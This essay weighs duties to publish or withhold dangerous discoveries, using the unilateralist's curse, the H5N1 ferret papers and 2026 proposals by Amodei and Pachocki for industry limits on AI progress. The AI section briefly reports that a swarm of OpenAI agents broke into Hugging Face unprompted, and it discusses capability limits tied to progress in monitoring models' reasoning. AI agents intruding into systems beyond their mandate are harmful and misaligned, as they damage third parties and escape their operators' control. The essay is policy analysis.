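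The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1942 that scientists treat their findings as common property, because every discovery builds on other people's work. The discoverer gets credit but doesn't own the finding, and keeping it secret violates the norm. Merton's example of a scientist who broke this norm was Henry Cavendish, who left much of his work on electricity unpublished. In the early 1770s Cavendish showed that the force between electric charges falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the same law in 1785, so the delay was about twelve years. Cavendish also anticipated Ohm's law, which relates current to voltage, by more than forty years. He seems to have gained nothing by his silence, and other people had to repeat the work.

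Benjamin Franklin gave a similar reason for declining the patent that the governor of Pennsylvania offered him on the iron stove he invented in the early 1740s. He wrote in his autobiography that we benefit from other people's inventions and should be glad to serve others with our own. A London ironmonger then copied the stove with changes that Franklin thought made it worse, patented the result and made "a little fortune". The University of Toronto avoided this problem with insulin by taking out patents and licensing them widely.

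Merton and Franklin both appeal to a debt. Nozick doubts that people can owe anything for benefits they never asked for. He imagines neighbours who set up a public-address system and take turns entertaining the street for a day. He denies that somebody who has enjoyed listening must give up a day when his turn comes. This is a fair reply to Franklin, who had benefited from earlier inventions only as everyone does. It is much less convincing for a scientist who accepted public money, or who tested a drug on volunteers who thought they were helping future patients. Such a scientist agreed to take those benefits and knew what people expected in return.

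### Disclosing and developing

If an inventor has a finished but unpublished cure, Singer, Merton and Franklin would all tell her to publish it. Nozick would defend her right to keep it, meaning only that nobody may take it from her. Unless publishing would require a serious sacrifice from her, her right to decide does not make keeping the cure a good decision.

Now suppose she has only an idea, and making it work would take her ten years. Singer's principle would probably require her to spend them, since a career matters less than thousands of lives, unless she could do as much good another way. But Singer's weaker version requires people to help only when they would sacrifice nothing morally significant, and ten years of somebody's life are surely significant. Merton's norm applies to findings, not to how long a scientist must work. Franklin gave away his design and let a friend with an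 iron furnace cast the plates. Nozick would regard making her do the work as forced labour.

On all of these views except Nozick's, she should still write the idea down and send it to somebody who might use it. That takes an afternoon, so even the weaker version of Singer's principle requires it. The duty to disclose also falls on her in particular, because nobody else can disclose an idea that only she has. Once she has disclosed it, anyone with the right skills can develop it, and she has no more obligation to do so than they have. This difference between the duties matters less if a written description is not enough, as with the gas lasers that laboratories could not copy from papers alone. If she had to spend years teaching other people, disclosing the idea would take nearly as much effort as developing it.

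The third case is a cure whose publication would also teach people to make a weapon. Suppose that the cure saves 1,000 lives a year, and that publishing it creates a 1 percent yearly chance of an attack that kills 200,000 people. The expected death toll from attacks is then 2,000 a year, twice the number of lives saved. Singer's principle no longer supports publication, and anyone who treats Merton's norm as absolute gets the wrong answer. But the inventor still has no excuse for withholding the cure entirely. If she licensed it in confidence to one careful manufacturer, and that cut the risk to a tenth, the cure would still save 1,000 lives a year, and expected deaths from attacks would fall to 200. She would then have the extra work of finding and supervising the manufacturer.

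Her property right does not settle this case either. It may entitle her to keep the cure to herself, but publishing it would endanger people who never agreed to the risk. Someone has to judge how large that risk is, and several people with the same knowledge may judge it differently.

### The most optimistic holder decides

Suppose that five laboratories could each release a technology, and that releasing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory considers the question honestly and independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding in favour. A release by any one of them is enough, so:

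chance of a wrong release = 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It resembles an auction in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. It can happen even when nobody is selfish or biased. In one of their examples, many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few rabbits could do little harm, did so in 1859, and they went on to destroy large areas of farmland. Szilard's first attempt to keep fission research secret failed for a similar reason, because one unwilling laboratory was enough to end it.

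The effect reverses when any one party can block a release. If five parties must all agree to a release that would do good, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly opposing it, the chance that at least one blocks it is 41 percent. The next table compares four ways of deciding, assuming that each party is wrong 10 percent of the time in either direction.

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance that a good release is stopped |
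|---|---|---|
| Any one of five can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any one of five can block | 0.001% | 41% |
| One party decides for everyone | 10% | 10% |
| A majority of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The curse counts against release when any one party can release, and against restraint when any one party can block, so it doesn't support secrecy in general. Golden Rice needed regulators and courts to agree, and in 2024 one court stopped it. But a harmful release is often harder to reverse than a harmful block, which may justify some extra caution. The majority's very low error rate depends on the parties making mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same flawed study, they would tend to be wrong together, and a vote would be little better than one party's opinion.

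### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues say that people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, and suggest three ways to do so. They can share their evidence and reasoning. They can each correct their estimate by asking what it would mean if everyone else who could have acted had decided against it. Or they can keep their own opinion but leave the decision to the law, an existing institution or a vote.

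The correction can be large. In one of the paper's examples, the true value of an initiative varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so do people's errors in estimating it. If only one person can act, she should do so whenever her estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1. But a holder often doesn't know how many others there are. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat also noticed that fission might produce a chain reaction, but at first he told nobody, so anyone counting the holders of that idea would have missed him.

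*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes a strong historical objection to this conformity. It argues that people who acted alone have done far more good than harm, and that a general rule against doing so would slow progress. It cites Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands before attending women in childbirth when most of his profession saw no need. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that a wider electorate might have supported him. They also accept that the curse may have done some good if people in the past were too deferential for other reasons.

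Deference can go wrong, as it did with the obstetric forceps. Hugh Chamberlen deferred to his father and brothers, who shared the secret, but all four men earned their living from it, and the women who needed forceps had no say. The principle of conformity is meant for people who are trying to serve the common good, so a vote among people who profit from a secret is a poor guide to whether they should keep it.

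### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two laboratories, Ron Fouchier's in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. The results might help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in birds, but they might also help somebody start a pandemic.

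Fouchier and Kawaoka submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which could only give advice, to review them. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that in December 2011 the board unanimously recommended against publishing either paper in full. It wanted the journals to omit the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the board did not intend to withhold those details from people with a legitimate need for them, so it was proposing a kind of staged release.

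In March 2012 the board changed its mind. It voted unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish a revised version of Fouchier's, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

Sharing evidence clearly had some effect, since a board that had unanimously opposed publication supported it about three months later. But six members still disagreed after seeing the same evidence as the other twelve. The discussion could not include everyone with a stake in the result, because the details themselves were dangerous. It also started late, after Fouchier had told a conference that his experiment had worked and that the result was "very bad news", so other virologists already knew that it was possible.

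It is harder to say what the correction for other holders would have implied. Two laboratories had made such a virus, and by the figures above, each should have been more cautious than if it were the only one. But other virologists may have thought of the experiment and decided against it, and the two laboratories could not see their restraint and take it into account as evidence.

Deferring to the board worked better than its lack of power would suggest. The journals waited for its advice, so a larger group with no papers to publish took over a decision that two authors and two editors could have made. If the authors and editors had voted among themselves, they would probably have published at once. Bostrom and colleagues warn that a vote among people with the means to carry out an initiative leaves out many of its opponents, who may never have acquired those means because they thought it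 was a bad idea. A vote among the authors and editors would also have left out the people who would catch the virus.

The researchers' own pause had the same weakness. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, until the same 39 people and one more declared it over. They may well have been right to resume the work, but they decided for themselves whether the world was ready.

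From 2013 the US government reviewed some of these experiments before paying for them. As Epstein describes the rules, a department above the funding agency can refuse a proposal, but its approval does not oblige the agency to fund it. Either body can therefore block an experiment, which makes them more likely to stop a good one. That risk seems acceptable when a mistake could start a pandemic. Researchers also have to show that no safer method would answer the same question, a condition that resembles premise 4. If an experiment is refused in advance, nobody has a dangerous result to keep secret. But the rules covered only government-funded research, so a privately funded laboratory could still decide alone.

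### AI companies and openness

AI companies have money at stake whether they release a model or withhold it. Releasing it brings in revenue. Withholding it hides the company's methods and saves its best tool for its own research, and an industry-wide limit can stop smaller competitors from catching up. Publishing research can also be good for business, since Bostrom notes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publishing builds their reputations. A company's belief that its policy serves the public is therefore weak evidence that the policy does.

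Bostrom thinks that more openness about AI research would mostly do good in the short term, since it spreads useful techniques at very little cost. He worries about the period when somebody is close to building superintelligence. A developer that is a year ahead can spend several months on safety and still be ahead. If openness has reduced its lead to a week, any safety measure that takes longer could make the developer lose the race. He is more in favour of openness about safety methods and goals, and of letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans.

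Scott Alexander made the same point more bluntly in *Should AI Be Open?*, written when OpenAI was founded with a promise to share its work. He argued that if everyone has the designs, the most careless person in the world determines how fast AI advances. This is more pessimistic than the unilateralist's curse, because it assumes the person who decides may be reckless as well as mistaken. Alexander accepted that openness would prevent one company from gaining too much power, but thought that risk was much smaller than the risk of losing control of AI. His argument is strongest if AI improves suddenly and is hard to control, since gradual improvement would give other people time to respond to a careless developer.

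### Proposals for shared limits

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the improvement of its models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Now, he wrote, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

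Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. This was a sensible place to begin because a company loses little by doing it alone, and nobody could check a promise to slow down without such access.

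On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a more specific limit in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would agree not to go beyond a certain level of capability until they had reached a milestone in monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to the methods that rely on reading a model's written reasoning. He would measure capability partly by perplexity, and he reports its logarithm. If L is the log-perplexity, and he is using natural logarithms as is usual, the probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) is, on a geometric average:

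e^(−L)

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, or a probability of 37 percent. GPT-4 scored 0.91, or 40 percent. A model that scored about 0.76, or 47 percent, began to solve important open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50 percent, but does not know what they will be. Small differences in score have accompanied very large differences in ability, so where the companies set the limit matters a great deal.

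Pachocki acknowledges the measure's weaknesses. Companies test their models on different data, and OpenAI tests on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check its figures. Training a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without improving its perplexity, so a developer could stay within a limit based on perplexity alone and still build a much more powerful model. This is presumably why he wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

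An agreed limit is a reasonable answer to the unilateralist's curse. Without one, the company most optimistic about safety can go ahead, and its competitors feel they have to follow. An agreement lets the companies decide together, but it also turns each company's private decision about its own product into a rule for everybody.

### Whether companies should set the terms

Some of Amodei's own statements support the case against leaving this decision to companies. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted his warning that, after authoritarian governments, "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". He pointed to their data centres, expertise and daily influence over millions of users. In his September essay, he wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI.

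Some critics think the calls for restraint are self-interested. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had filed a confidential draft for a share offering, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that some read Amodei's essay as a marketing ploy. China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Pachocki had also urged developers to slow down in an essay of 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

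However, the companies have made sacrifices. OpenAI showed competitors where it stood by publishing its perplexity scores. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI also dropped the release of Astra's successor after the model did worse in safety tests. Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or much of its commercial lead. These sacrifices suggest that the concern is sincere, but sincere people with a large stake in the answer can still be wrong in a predictable direction, so the companies aren't neutral judges.

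A vote among the companies would not remove a bias they share. Suppose commercial pressure raises each company's chance of wrongly favouring a release from 10 percent to 30 percent. If any one of five companies can release the technology alone, the chance of a wrong release rises from 41 to 83 percent. If a majority must agree, it rises from 0.9 to 16 percent. The vote still helps considerably, but the companies would wrongly approve a release more often than one unbiased outsider who is mistaken 10 percent of the time. Like the virologists, they would also be voting without the people who thought the work too dangerous to start.

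So far the companies have mostly been left to regulate themselves. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common* reports that on 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable. OpenAI says it will work on industry standards "with or without government support". Amodei's November essay proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how far AI may improve itself, and the overall pace of development. He also says that some kinds of coordination would need government support to be legal, since competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products.

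A company doesn't need anybody's permission to withhold its own model while legislators decide what to do. Nozick would defend the company's right to withhold it, and the company can still release the model later, whereas nobody can recall open weights. But owning a model does not give a company the right to endanger other people by building or running it. Elon Musk remarked that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Only the companies would then have access to the models that worry their own employees. Creating such a model affects everyone, so a public authority has a much better claim than the company to decide whether to allow it.

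Governments have their own biases and are not always willing to act. Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development, which may bring him into conflict with the new Democratic Congress, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that if everyone defers to national law, the country that thinks best of an initiative is the most likely to allow it. An American limit would stop the most optimistic American company from deciding for everyone else, but would still let the most optimistic government do so.
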